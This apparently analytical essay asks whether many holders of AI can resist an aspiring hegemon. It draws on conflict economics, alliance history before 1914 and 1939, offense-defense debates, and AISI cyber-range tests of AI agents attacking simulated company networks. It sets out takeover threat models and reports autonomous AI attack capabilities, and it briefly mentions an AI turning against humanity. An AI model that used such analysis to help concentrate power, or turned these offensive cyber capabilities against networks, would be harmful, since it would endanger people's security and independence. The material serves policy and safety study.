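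Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. Fighting must have strongly diminishing returns, which requires a low enough m, and every rival's income must stay above the minimum needed for survival. If either condition fails, the system may dissolve into a formless scramble or turn into a hierarchy. For AI holders, the main concern is hierarchy.

Decisiveness (m) determines whether an early lead shrinks or grows over repeated fights. Suppose the hegemon has 60 units and a holder has 4, both devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and the result determines what each controls in the next round. The ratio between them starts at 15:1. If m is 0.5, it falls to 3.9:1, then to 2:1 and then to 1.4:1, and any other value below 1 also shrinks the lead. If m is 1, the ratio stays at 15:1. Values above 1 widen the lead. At 1.5, the ratio rises to 58:1 and then to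 about 440:1, and the holder soon has practically nothing.

The income condition becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. With N equal rivals, a and b both equal to 1, and income proportional to productive effort, the fraction of resources that each rival devotes to fighting settles at m(N − 1)/(N − m). Suppose the hegemon and the ten holders have converged, so that each has about 9 of the 100 units. At m = 0.5, each spends 48 percent on fighting and has 4.8 units left. At m = 0.8, each spends 78 percent and has about 2 left. If a holder needs 3 units to keep its computers running, the income condition fails at m = 0.8, even though m is below 1.

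Decisiveness is not the same thing as the attack ratio, and the two can be combined. Let r be the attack ratio, and let an attacker with A units conquer a defender with D units with probability

A^m / (A^m + (r × D)^m)

The earlier threshold of 15:1 is then the ratio at which a lone holder has an even chance. At 20:1, the hegemon's chance of conquering the holder is about 5 percent if m is 10, but 43 percent if m is 1. After three attempts at 43 percent, the holder has less than one chance in five of still being free. Low decisiveness therefore protects weak holders if they lose only part of what they have in a defeat, but endangers them if they lose everything in a single defeat, which is the outcome sought by an aspiring hegemon that wants lasting control.

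### Do the weak fight harder or give up?

Small rivals sometimes do much better in these models than their resources suggest. Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power, and Caruso explains it in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*. A poor contestant gives up little by fighting, since it could not have produced much anyway, and stands to gain part of what its rich opponent produces. In the basic model with two contestants and m = 1, they end with equal incomes as long as neither starts with more than three times the other's resources. Beyond that ratio, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting.

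The hegemon and one holder are well beyond that point. The holder puts all 4 of its units into fighting. The hegemon's best reply is to put 12 into fighting and produce with the other 48. They split the output in proportion to their fighting, so the hegemon gets 36 and the holder gets 12, three times what it started with. The result favors small holders, but it relies on two strong assumptions, that everything the hegemon produces can be seized and that the hegemon can't eliminate its opponent.

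In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, Papazyan (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, successive generations of rivals inherit power, invest in more, and compete for a prize that only one can win. The chance of winning depends on the difference between rivals' power, whereas Hirshleifer's formula above uses the ratio. An extra unit of power is therefore worth most to rivals who are closely matched. Those who fall behind get little from investing, so they invest less and fall further behind, which economists call the discouragement effect.

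In Papazyan's model, competition can push everyone in a small society toward equal power, but in a sufficiently large society equality becomes unstable and power ends up with one ruler or a few. This gives some reason to doubt that a world with very many AI holders is safer than one with several, at least if each competes only for itself. The result depends mainly on the difference formula and on costs that rise more than proportionally with the speed of investment.

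Which model fits better depends on whether a holder that is far behind can still gain something useful from more effort. It can if defensive saturation is within its reach, because the effort needed to get there doesn't depend on how far ahead the hegemon is. But in a race for the best AI system, a small improvement to a hopelessly inferior system may well be useless.

Hirshleifer also treats each rival as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, models rivals as groups whose members each decide how much to contribute, and finds that they can coexist even when decisiveness is above 1. This is probably because members free-ride on one another's fighting, so every group fights less. The number of groups that can coexist still falls as decisiveness rises, and it grows as fighting requires more resources.

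Obedient AI could change this. A hegemon that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would come closer to Hirshleifer's single actor. Free riding would then hold back only the coalition, whose members would still be separate owners, each tempted to leave the work to the rest.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects that Hirshleifer covers only the kind of anarchy in which people settle disputes by violence. Other scholars have found more peaceful possibilities. Michael Taylor showed that cooperation can be stable without a government if the parties meet repeatedly and value the future benefits more than the immediate gain from cheating (summarized in Powell and Stringham 2009, *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*). Repeated interaction could help holders keep a coalition together, but it helps less against the hegemon, because an actor that expects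 to win permanent control doesn't expect later rounds in which others could punish it.

### Private defense, spillovers and shared defense

How hard it is to get holders to defend themselves adequately depends on how one holder's spending affects the others. Suppose each of ten holders has protection equal to its own spending plus some fraction β of everyone else's. Suppose also that an extra unit of protection is worth 2 divided by the holder's current protection, so poorly protected holders value it more. Each holder then spends until it has 2 units of protection, including what it gets from the others.

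| Effect of one unit of spending on each other holder | β | What each spends if it decides alone | What would be best for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half a unit of protection | 0.5 | 0.36 | 2 |
| A full unit of protection | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| A loss, because attacks move to the others | −0.05 | 3.64 | 2 |

The original argument is right about the first row, where defense is purely private, because each holder spends the right amount without any agreement. A holder that stores its secrets on a computer with no network connection comes close to this case.

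Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analyzed the case in the third row in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated a military alliance's deterrence as a good that benefits every member once any member pays for it. Each member weighs the cost of another unit against its own benefit and ignores what its allies gain, so the alliance spends too little. In the table, ten holders provide a total of 2 units when 20 would be best.

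When members value protection unequally, the one who values it most may provide all of it. Suppose one holder, such as a large software company, values protection ten times as much as each of the others. It buys 20 units by itself, and the other nine contribute nothing because they already have far more than the 2 units they would have paid for. Olson and Zeckhauser expected large allies to carry a disproportionate share of the burden for this reason. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* explains that Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has reason to see the good provided. Many software users belong to such a group without knowing it, since the developer repairs flaws without anyone asking them to join a coalition.

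Todd Sandler's joint-product model, which he developed with several co-authors from the late 1970s, covers the cases in between. In this model, military spending yields several products at once. Nuclear deterrence may protect a whole alliance. Troops can also protect an ally's border, but their cover gets thinner as the territory grows. Other benefits, such as keeping order at home, go only to the country that pays. The larger the share of the benefit a member keeps, the closer its spending comes to the right amount for the alliance. A holder that searches for flaws in code only it uses keeps nearly all the benefit, while one that searches a widely used library mostly helps others.

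Some holders may also be unable to protect themselves even if their own defenses are excellent. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal use the example of airlines that transfer baggage to one another. An airline can screen the bags it accepts, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag that another airline failed to screen.

Let p be the chance of a direct attack on an unprotected holder, L the loss, and q the chance that trouble spreads from any one unprotected neighbor. With k unprotected neighbors, protecting oneself is worth

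p × L × (1 − q)^k

With p = 0.2, L = 100 and q = 0.1, protection is worth 20 units to the tenth holder if all nine neighbors are protected. If none are, it is worth only 7.7, because an attack will probably come through one of them anyway. At a price of 12, a holder buys protection only if at least five of the nine others have it, so the stable outcomes are that everyone buys or nobody does. The holders therefore have a collective action problem even though protection costs much less than the loss it prevents. They need assurance that others will buy more than they need a coalition, and persuading five of them to go first may be enough to bring in the rest.

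The last row of the table describes protection that makes the neighbors less safe. A visible steering-wheel lock may send a thief to the next car, whereas a hidden tracking device makes every car riskier to steal. In the attrition example at 3:1, a holder that raises its defense from 4 units to 5 now takes 15 units to conquer. The hegemon conquers five weaker holders first and runs out of units, so one extra unit of defense makes the holder completely safe. That is a sensible choice for each holder, but it works mostly by making that holder stronger than the others. If all ten do the same, the hegemon still conquers four of them, and the ten extra units save one holder.

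Holders who cannot or will not arrange shared defense among themselves might buy it from someone stronger. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) compare protection by self-governing groups with protection by profit-seeking rulers, such as kings or mafia bosses. Self-government is best for the population but has trouble lasting. More typically, lords compete to provide protection, and they can spend as much on coercion as collective protection saved. People may end up as badly off as they would be without a protector, or worse off.

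Powell and Stringham's survey includes a related argument by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who expected one of several competing protection firms to become dominant and eventually a monopoly. Others in the survey, including Murray Rothbard, expected competing firms to keep each other in check. If Nozick's argument applies to AI, a single powerful defender that holders rely on to escape one hegemon may become the next hegemon.

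### The cost of staying free

Holders want to survive, but they also want resources left for other purposes. A lone holder in the example is safe at an attack ratio of 30:1 if it devotes just over 2 of its 4 units to defense, but at 16:1 it must devote 3.75. It needs no ally in either case, though at 16:1 it has only 0.25 units left for anything else.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two equal states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They find that welfare follows a U-shape as the advantage shifts from defense to offense. Welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, because a small amount of arms keeps the peace. It falls as attack gets easier, because deterrence requires more arms. It is lowest in the middle, where states spend heavily on arms in peacetime and wars are long and destructive if they break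 out. When offense has a large advantage, welfare recovers somewhat, because war is likely but tends to be short and to involve less arming.

Arms matter most when neither attack nor defense has a large advantage, because being the attacker or the defender does not decide the outcome in that case. When attackers nearly always win, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, and when defenders nearly always win, an extra division changes little.

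The need to keep spending on arms in peacetime can give states a reason to go to war. In the simplest version of the model, states spend a fixed amount on arms for as long as peace lasts, while the winner of a war eliminates its rival and can stop spending. Suppose each state has resources of 1 per period, and each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before it. The disputed issues are worth 0.2, the rival's territory is worth 0.5, and war leaves the winner with a lasting cost of 0.3 per period. If both states spend 20 percent of their resources on arms, an attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a 66 percent chance of success. If they spend 40 percent, a chance just above 51 percent is enough.

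In the same model, the weak can be safe whatever the offense-defense balance. With arms at 20 percent, even an attack that is certain to succeed isn't worthwhile if the lasting cost of war is above 0.73. A holder that can raise the cost of its conquest above that level needs neither strong defenses nor allies. But a state may attack even when defenders have the advantage if the prize is large enough, as it could be when the prize is control over everyone else.

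The recovery on the right-hand side of the U comes partly from one state absorbing the other, after which nobody has to arm, so it should not reassure anyone who wants to prevent a takeover. Bressler and colleagues count the loser's payoff as zero and judge welfare by what states can expect before they know who will lose. They add that voluntary union is better than conquest, since it removes the burden of arms without a war. They leave out third parties who might join the weaker side, so they don't show how much ten holders who could form alliances would lose in the middle of the U. Holders may need each other most there, since allies can divide a burden that would exhaust each of them separately.

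### Counting each side as attacker and defender

In the 60-unit example, the hegemon is always the attacker. In a real conflict, holders might want to strike first, or to remove a hegemon that has already won. A single ratio doesn't cover these cases, because attacking the hegemon may be much easier or harder than attacking a holder.

An essay from the blog The Course Correct, drawing on Glaser and Kaufmann, sets out a *compound* balance for this purpose. One multiplies the attack ratio when the first side attacks by the attack ratio when the second side does. The essay imagines a country with exposed borders and a mountainous neighbor that has built its forces for attack. If the exposed country attacks, it must spend 3 for each 1 its neighbor spends on defense. If the neighbor attacks, it spends 1 for each 6 that the exposed country spends on defense. The compound balance is

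3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2

This favors offense for both sides. The exposed country is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so attacking is the easier way for it to protect itself. Its neighbor is good at both but better at attacking. Someone who looked only at the 3:1 ratio would have expected peace. If the exposed country fortifies its border until the second ratio rises from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1, and both sides do better by waiting.

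Better defense in one conflict can also weaken a restraint in another. In the same essay, a third country holds a biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The new walls remove that fear. Something similar could happen among AI holders. A hegemon that depends on the same networks and suppliers as its victims has reason not to wreck them, but it loses that reason if the victims cut themselves off for safety.

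A high compound balance makes war less attractive to everyone, but it also protects whoever is already on top. As The Course Correct notes, strong defenses at home don't help a country neutralize an adversary whose defenses are even stronger. Suppose an attacker needs three units for each unit of defense, whichever side is attacking. Six holders can stop the hegemon at this ratio, but all ten have only 40 units between them and would need 180 to dislodge it from a position it defends with all 60 of its own. They could dislodge it only if the attack ratio were below 0.67:1, and at that ratio none of them could have resisted an attack by the hegemon. Defensive saturation would strengthen the hegemon's position further, since no coalition of any size could successfully attack it along the routes it had covered.

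After five conquests at 3:1, attrition has used up all the hegemon's units, while the five surviving holders still have 20 between them. This is their one chance to free the others, and they have to attack together to take it. Each is safe for now behind its own defenses, but if they all stay there, the hegemon can rebuild from what it has taken. Once it has 20 units to defend with, the survivors would need 60 to remove it.

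## Historical evidence on alliances, conquest and beliefs about defense

In the models, holders know the attack ratio when they decide whether they need allies, but governments have had to guess it, and most of Europe's leaders guessed wrong before both world wars. Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that these guesses largely explain why the powers behaved so differently toward their allies in 1914 and in 1939. Their study is probably the closest thing in alliance history to a test of the claim that holders don't need each other where defense is strong.

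### Two opposite mistakes

Christensen and Snyder started from a puzzle in the work of Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains much of what states do by the number of great powers. Waltz held that when there are several great powers, in what is called a *multipolar* world, they are prone to two opposite mistakes: buck-passing and *chain-ganging*, in which states bind themselves so tightly to their allies that they must join any war an ally enters. Waltz saw chain-ganging before the First World War and buck-passing before the Second. He expected neither in a world with only two great powers, because each could survive losing a small ally and no third party could stop its rival for it.

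Chain-ganging requires allies that are few and roughly equal in power. If Austria-Hungary had collapsed in 1914, Germany would have stood alone in the middle of Europe, so it couldn't restrain Austria by threatening to stay out of an Austrian war.

A theory that allows for both mistakes can't tell a government which one it is about to make. Christensen and Snyder took the missing variable from Jervis: whether offense or defense has the advantage. They then found that they had to change it to what leaders *believed* about the advantage. Their prediction for a multipolar world has two halves:

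- If leaders think conquest is quick and easy, they expect an important ally to fall unless they help it at once. They commit themselves in advance and without conditions.
- If leaders think conquest is slow and costly, they expect others to hold out alone, and they expect even a victorious aggressor to come out of the war weakened. They wait.

If AI holders behave in the same way, they may go without allies because they *think* defense is strong, even where it isn't.

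### Before 1914

Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for a quick, decisive defeat of France and then a campaign against Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, the head of the General Staff who devised it, knew that modern firepower helped troops in trenches. But he thought an attacker could go around the trenches and use railways to beat its enemies one at a time, defeating France before Russia had mobilized. His mentor, the elder Moltke, had meant to hold a defensive line against France while fighting a limited war in the east, which might have kept France out altogether. Schlieffen, who overrated the French army, believed it would overrun that line rather easily. Under his plan, a war over eastern Europe would therefore begin with a German attack on France. The plan also left few troops facing Russia, so Germany depended more on Austria and had to run greater risks to keep Austria strong.

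France exaggerated the attacker's advantages too. In 1909 it gave Russia only weak support in a showdown over Bosnia, and Russia did much the same to France in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. After that crisis, French leaders came to see war with Germany as close to inevitable and decided that fighting without Russia would be worse than joining a Balkan quarrel on Russia's side. When Austria mobilized part of its army in late 1912, the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Russia was more cautious because a review had found its stocks too low for a war. France also offered to pay for railways that would speed a Russian attack on East Prussia.

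Russia's change of mind is the best evidence for the theory. As late as 1910, its General Staff expected Germany to strike Russia first in any war over the Balkans, and still resisted a tighter alliance with France. Soon afterward it became almost certain that Germany would strike France first. Russia could then have let France and Germany exhaust each other, as some Russians advised. Instead it tightened the alliance, because its planners now feared that France would collapse within weeks and leave Germany free to turn east. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia without waiting for full mobilization, or even for the attacking units' supply trains. Germany moved two army corps away from the west, which may have helped France a little at the battle of the Marne. It also destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

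Because the Channel and its fleet protected it, Britain planned to send only about four divisions at first, and it left most of the fighting to France and Russia until 1916, when both seemed close to collapse. David Lloyd George, then a minister, had predicted in 1912 that a German offensive in France would bog down. It did, and British buck-passing did relatively little harm because France held.

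### In 1938 and 1939

Leaders who had lived through four years of trench warfare expected the next war to be just as slow, so they did not form tight alliances. Hitler could therefore attack isolated countries one after another, without having to consider whether he could beat all of Europe at once. Christensen and Snyder think a tight alliance between France and the Soviet Union might have forced him to attempt something like the Schlieffen Plan.

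France had its best chance in September 1938, when Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia. To defeat 34 good Czech divisions behind strong fortifications, Germany would have had to use most of its army and air force. That would have left eight divisions in the west, where France would have had a seven-to-one advantage. The Siegfried Line, Germany's western fortifications, had 517 bunkers and was about 5 percent complete. Yet at the Munich conference France and Britain let Hitler take the Czech borderlands, and he occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March. When France declared war over Poland in September 1939, the Siegfried Line had 11,283 bunkers, and Germany had 35 divisions for the west while it was fighting the Poles.

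The French chose the worse moment because Britain had changed its position. It had offered no help over Czechoslovakia, but in 1939 it guaranteed Poland and began to enlarge its army. French leaders believed they would lose a long war alone but win a defensive one with Britain fully mobilized, so their main aim was to get Britain to share the burden. Expense was one reason they left the Belgian border without a Maginot Line. Another was that the gap would draw Britain into a joint defense of Belgium and the Netherlands. The British war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, wanted to announce that no British army would ever come, so that France would have to close the gap itself.

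Most of Hore-Belisha's colleagues wanted to send something, but as little as possible. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought French defenses so strong that Hitler might not attack them. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, wrote in early 1938 that British policy assumed France could hold out without a British army and that the war would be long. He was sure both assumptions would prove false.

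Stalin meant to join the war last and decide its outcome. In 1938 he promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did. Poland stood in the way of Soviet troops, so France would have done most of the fighting. He overrated France and Britain, calling them "unquestionably stronger" than Germany, and he overrated defense. One of his generals, D. G. Pavlov, had come back from the Spanish Civil War convinced that massed tanks couldn't break through. When France fell in 1940, Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Christensen and Snyder believe Stalin would have attacked Germany at once, as the tsar had in 1914, if he had known that Germany could conquer France in a month.

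In their view, defense also discouraged states more directly from helping allies. France could relieve Czechoslovakia or Poland only by attacking Germany from behind, and French generals expected such an attack to be slow and bloody. Strong defenses, or the belief in them, protect an aggressor's rear while it conquers someone else. AI holders would face the same difficulty when helping a victim means attacking the hegemon, but less of it when they can strengthen the victim directly, for example by sending it a software fix.

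### What a wrong belief costs

Christensen and Snyder conclude that soldiers' and policymakers' beliefs about the offense-defense balance were "almost exactly wrong" before both world wars. In 1914 technology favored the defender, but leaders rushed to attack. By the late 1930s conditions favored the attacker much more than in 1914, but Germany's opponents stayed behind their defenses. Christensen and Snyder suggest two reasons without trying to decide between them. One is that people expect the next war to resemble the last major one, and the wars before 1914 had often been short. The other is that armies tend to prefer offensive plans, and civilians had much less control over them in 1914 than in the 1930s.

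A holder can therefore lose because it wrongly believes it can stand alone. In the earlier example, the hegemon has 60 units and the ten holders have 4 units each. If every holder thinks the attack ratio is 20:1, none will look for allies. If the ratio is really 5:1, the hegemon can conquer any of them, although any four together could have stopped it. The opposite mistake is less harmful here. Holders who believe the ratio is 5:1 when it is really 20:1 will survive, though they will spend resources on a coalition they didn't need.

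Suppose a holder gives up a tenth of what it has to join a coalition, would lose everything if defeated, and can count on the coalition to hold. Joining is then worthwhile if its chance of being defeated alone is above 10 percent, so even a holder 85 percent sure of its own defenses should join. Membership can also be dangerous, as it was in 1914. If it brings a 10 percent chance of ruin in a war an ally started, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of being defeated alone is above 19 percent.

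The two world wars fit this asymmetry fairly well. The false belief that attackers had the advantage helped turn a Balkan dispute into a catastrophic war in 1914, but Germany didn't win control of Europe. The false belief that defenders had the advantage brought Germany much closer to control in the Second World War. By 1941, 40 percent of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders, so each conquest helped supply the next. Britain survived its mistake partly because of the Channel, and the Soviet Union partly because of its enormous territory, but a small AI holder may have no comparable protection.

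Van Evera holds that leaders believe offense is dominant more often than it is, and that beliefs about the balance affect the risk of war even more than the balance itself does. If so, overestimating offense, which leads to too many commitments, is the more common mistake. That is only mildly reassuring, because the rarer mistake of overestimating defense favors a hegemon.

A belief in strong defense protects a holder only if the potential attacker shares it. Christensen and Snyder suggest that Germany attacked nobody in the late 1880s because each of its opponents looked too well defended to conquer. In the late 1930s, the countries that wanted to keep the peace had more confidence in defense than Germany did. That confidence kept them from helping one another and didn't deter Hitler.

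Confidence in defense does not always discourage countries from helping each other. Chamberlain gave way at Munich partly because he overestimated the threat of German bombing. He then moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought that a German air attack would probably fail, which made it easier for him to stand by Poland. An AI holder that trusts its own defenses may likewise be more willing to take risks for a neighbor, but less willing if it also trusts the neighbor's defenses.

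### Rival explanations

Christensen and Snyder consider several other reasons why the powers behaved differently in the 1930s:

| Rival explanation | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Ideology kept France and the Soviet Union apart | Republican France had allied with the tsar's autocracy |
| Poland and other new states separated the Soviet Union from Germany | Stalin shared a border with Hitler after September 1939 and still waited |
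| Leaders had learned that tight alliances cause wars | They found little evidence of this, but it was not a major focus of their research |
| Leaders wanted above all to avoid casualties | France would then have left Poland to its fate and hoped that Hitler went east |
| Germany was stronger than in 1914 | Weak states wait behind defenses only if they trust those defenses, and otherwise they strike first |
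| States balance when they are the next target and wait when they are not | Russia did the opposite before 1914 |

The answer on ideology seems too quick, because the tsar had no plans to overthrow the French Republic, while the Soviet Union had spent years supporting parties that did. The answer on casualties is better, because the guarantee to Poland is very hard to explain if France only wanted to save lives.

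A more serious problem is that some leaders may have chosen a policy first and then adopted beliefs about defense to fit it. During the Munich crisis, Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western defenses would be "a modernized Somme", referring to one of the bloodiest battles of the previous war, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. He also described the half-built German line as formidable, while predicting that Germany would easily get through the elaborate Czech fortifications. In Britain, the military writer B. H. Liddell Hart first decided that the country should not send a large army to the continent, and only later worked out why tanks would favor the defender.

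Christensen and Snyder admit all this, but reply that there was also a real belief, at least in France, that the two countries together could hold Germany off as they had before. That seems right, but it means that beliefs about the balance were partly a result of buck-passing as well as a cause of it. AI holders could deceive themselves in the same way, since a holder that wants to avoid the burden of a coalition has a motive to believe any report that defense has the advantage.

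### Later tests and critics

Christensen and Snyder built their theory around the two cases it explains, and the same few powers appear in both, so it is more a plausible account of those cases than a tested law. They suggested other applications, such as reading the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 as chain-ganging, but didn't pursue them. *Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940* (Christensen 1997) extended the period under study by half a century. It is part of an effort to combine the effectiveness of offensive and defensive doctrines with the number of great powers and the distribution of strength among them. The distribution of strength matters a great deal for AI holders. Stalin misjudged both France's strength and the advantage of defense, and either mistake alone could have made waiting look safe.

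Shirkey and Savic (2017) treat balancing as a commitment problem and apply a model of buck-passing under uncertainty to western Europe in the 1930s.

Tierney made the sharpest attack on the 1914 case in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011), arguing that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War. The argument draws in part on research into how allies restrain each other. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that they had only tried to explain why wars in Europe spread across the whole continent, not why wars begin. That is a fair reading of their 1990 article, which describes alliances as magnifying local disputes. Tierney's criticism therefore leaves largely intact the part of their argument that matters to AI holders, who need to know who will come to whose aid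 once an aspiring hegemon has moved.

Other critics doubted that the theory was still *realist*, meaning roughly that it explained international politics by power, as Waltz had. Vasquez (1997) argued in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* that the many amendments to Waltz's claim that states balance against power were a sign that the research was degenerating. In *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* (1997), Christensen and Snyder replied that their version explains more than the original and adds little to it. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, welcomed the attempt to combine theories but objected that the explanation rests on beliefs, which come from past wars and domestic politics rather than from power.

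The theory's label matters little for AI holders, but Legro and Moravcsik's objection has a practical implication. If holders' beliefs can be far from the facts, even a perfect measurement of the attack ratio wouldn't be enough to predict whether they form a coalition. We would also need to know what they had experienced and whom they listened to.

James Fearon argued in a 1995 conference paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, that easy conquest might make states more careful rather than more aggressive, since a war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but reports that very few policymakers in history have reasoned this way. An aspiring hegemon with obedient AI might weigh the risk more calmly than the general staffs of 1914 did, so the scarcity of past examples shouldn't settle the question.

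The theory also depends on geography. It fits a checkerboard, in which each country's neighbor is its enemy and its neighbor's neighbor is its friend. Christensen and Snyder expected it to help less where sea and air power matter most, and computer networks have even less of a front line than the sea or air. The number of parties also matters. France was essential to Russia in 1914, but hardly any of a million AI holders would be essential to the rest. Chain-ganging therefore seems unlikely except among the few largest holders, while buck-passing could be worse than it was in the 1930s.

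### Has the balance ever changed much?

Mistakes about the offense-defense balance would matter less if it rarely changed, because experience would eventually correct them. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that it does rarely change, even through technological revolutions. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per person since 1400. The rate swings widely but shows almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. He adds that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s without giving either hackers or defenders a decisive advantage. His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that helps attackers may not give anyone much of a net advantage.

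O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects first that war deaths do not measure the balance, which exists between particular opponents rather than across the whole world. In theory, deaths could also rise under either balance, since easy conquest should make wars more frequent and strong defense should make them longer. Treating high death counts as a sign of strong offense would misjudge cases from both world wars. Defense was strong on the western front in 1914, where the fighting killed millions, while offense was strong in May 1940, when France fell after far fewer deaths.

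O'Keefe suggests looking at territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent. Territory is closer to what AI holders care about, but it doesn't measure the attack ratio either. Large states may have absorbed small ones because they had far more resources, even though each conquest used more of them than the defense it overcame. The trend toward larger states has also reversed at times. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up.

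O'Keefe's most damaging point is that a state with a brief advantage can use it to conquer another permanently, whatever the long-run average. Knowing that the advantage won't last also gives the state a reason to hurry. Because an aspiring hegemon wants lasting control, the lowest attack ratio during a few bad months could matter more than the average over six centuries. Tabarrok's evidence is still useful against a different claim, that new technology regularly lets small groups ruin whole societies.

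O'Keefe was writing about an AI that has turned against humanity, which might release a poison that harms only living things. An obedient AI has a human owner whom the poison could also harm, so Tabarrok's point about attackers having to defend applies better to the hegemon considered here. But it doesn't apply to every attack. For example, someone who discovers a software flaw can quietly repair their own copy before attacking everyone else's.

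O'Keefe notes that the graph shows no wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide before 1600 and several a century since, which suggests that weapons have become more destructive. A commenter on the post attributed the peaks to how widely wars spread. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but barely registered worldwide, whereas in the twentieth century much of the planet fought at the same time. On that reading, alliances may explain the peaks as well as weapons do.

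### Measuring the balance before a war

Any estimate of the attack ratio made before a war is a guess about fighting that hasn't happened. The staff exercises Lynn-Jones imagined would produce a number, but it would depend on someone's judgment about what happens when the tanks reach the guns. In 1938, the person making that judgment would probably have been a veteran of the First World War trenches.

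Fighting can also mislead people about the offense-defense balance, as Pavlov's lesson from Spain did. In 1940, even Hitler, who was usually optimistic about offensives, expected the armored thrust through the Ardennes to bring only a limited victory, and many of his generals expected less. Christensen and Snyder cite Jack Levy's 1984 warning that the balance is hard for both social scientists and policymakers to measure.

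Scholars still dispute whether a meaningful offense-defense balance exists. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, concludes that it does, and that it affects the risk of war by making aggression more or less feasible. But he denies that states can escape the security dilemma by recognizing defensive weapons as defensive, because an aggressor has every reason to hide its intentions until it is ready to attack.

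Scholars can't reliably measure the overall offense-defense balance before a war, but they can often measure parts of a particular matchup. In September 1938 one could in principle have counted the bunkers and divisions on Germany's western border, and those numbers supported the right conclusion, unlike the general belief that attacks fail. AI holders should probably trust specific tests of their own defenses more than any claim that an era favors defense. Unlike a general staff, they can attack copies of their own software as often as they like. But they can only test it against the tools they have, and a hegemon may have better ones.

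## Controlled tests of AI in cyberattack and cyberdefense

Lynn-Jones imagined giving an attacker more and more money until it beat a fixed defense. In some roughly similar tests of AI, researchers build a computer network, leave its defenses unchanged, and record how far an AI agent gets as it uses more computing power. Most of these tests measure attack in detail but barely measure defense, so they provide only the attacker's side of an attack ratio.

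### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. An AI agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI calls simulations like this *cyber ranges*.

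An early version of Claude Opus 5 completed the whole chain in eight of ten attempts, according to test results that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

No model had completed the chain before April. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed only part of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run with that model at about $85 (£65). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. In later tests, an updated Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

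The network in these tests is barely defended, so the results don't show that attack takes fewer resources than defense. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and makes sure that a route to the goal exists. The ranges record signs of an intruder, but nobody acts on them. AISI concludes only that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside.

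A newer range, "Doing Life", adds some basic protection. Every machine has antivirus software, old and insecure protocols are off, and machines must sign their traffic cryptographically to prevent tampering. No model that AISI had tested by July could complete the range, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. More capable models have come out since, so the last step may no longer stop them. For the attack ratio, it would be more useful to know how much more computing an attacker needs because of the protections.

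Newer models don't always do better. Mythos Preview completed a third range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the newer Opus 5 never completed it.

The lack of defenders probably inflates the success of weak attackers more than that of strong ones. If an attacker succeeds once in ten attempts and failure costs it only computing, 22 attempts at $85 each give it a 90 percent chance of getting through at least once, for less than $2,000. If the defender has a 50 percent chance of noticing each failed attempt and locking the attacker out for good, the attacker's overall chance drops to 18 percent. An attacker that succeeds eight times in ten still has an 89 percent chance against the same defender. Noticing failed attacks would therefore protect holders from one another much better than from a hegemon with superior AI. To stop the hegemon, a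 defender would have to catch it during a successful attack, which these ranges don't test.

### How fast attackers are improving

AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit weaknesses in a system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses these tasks to estimate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

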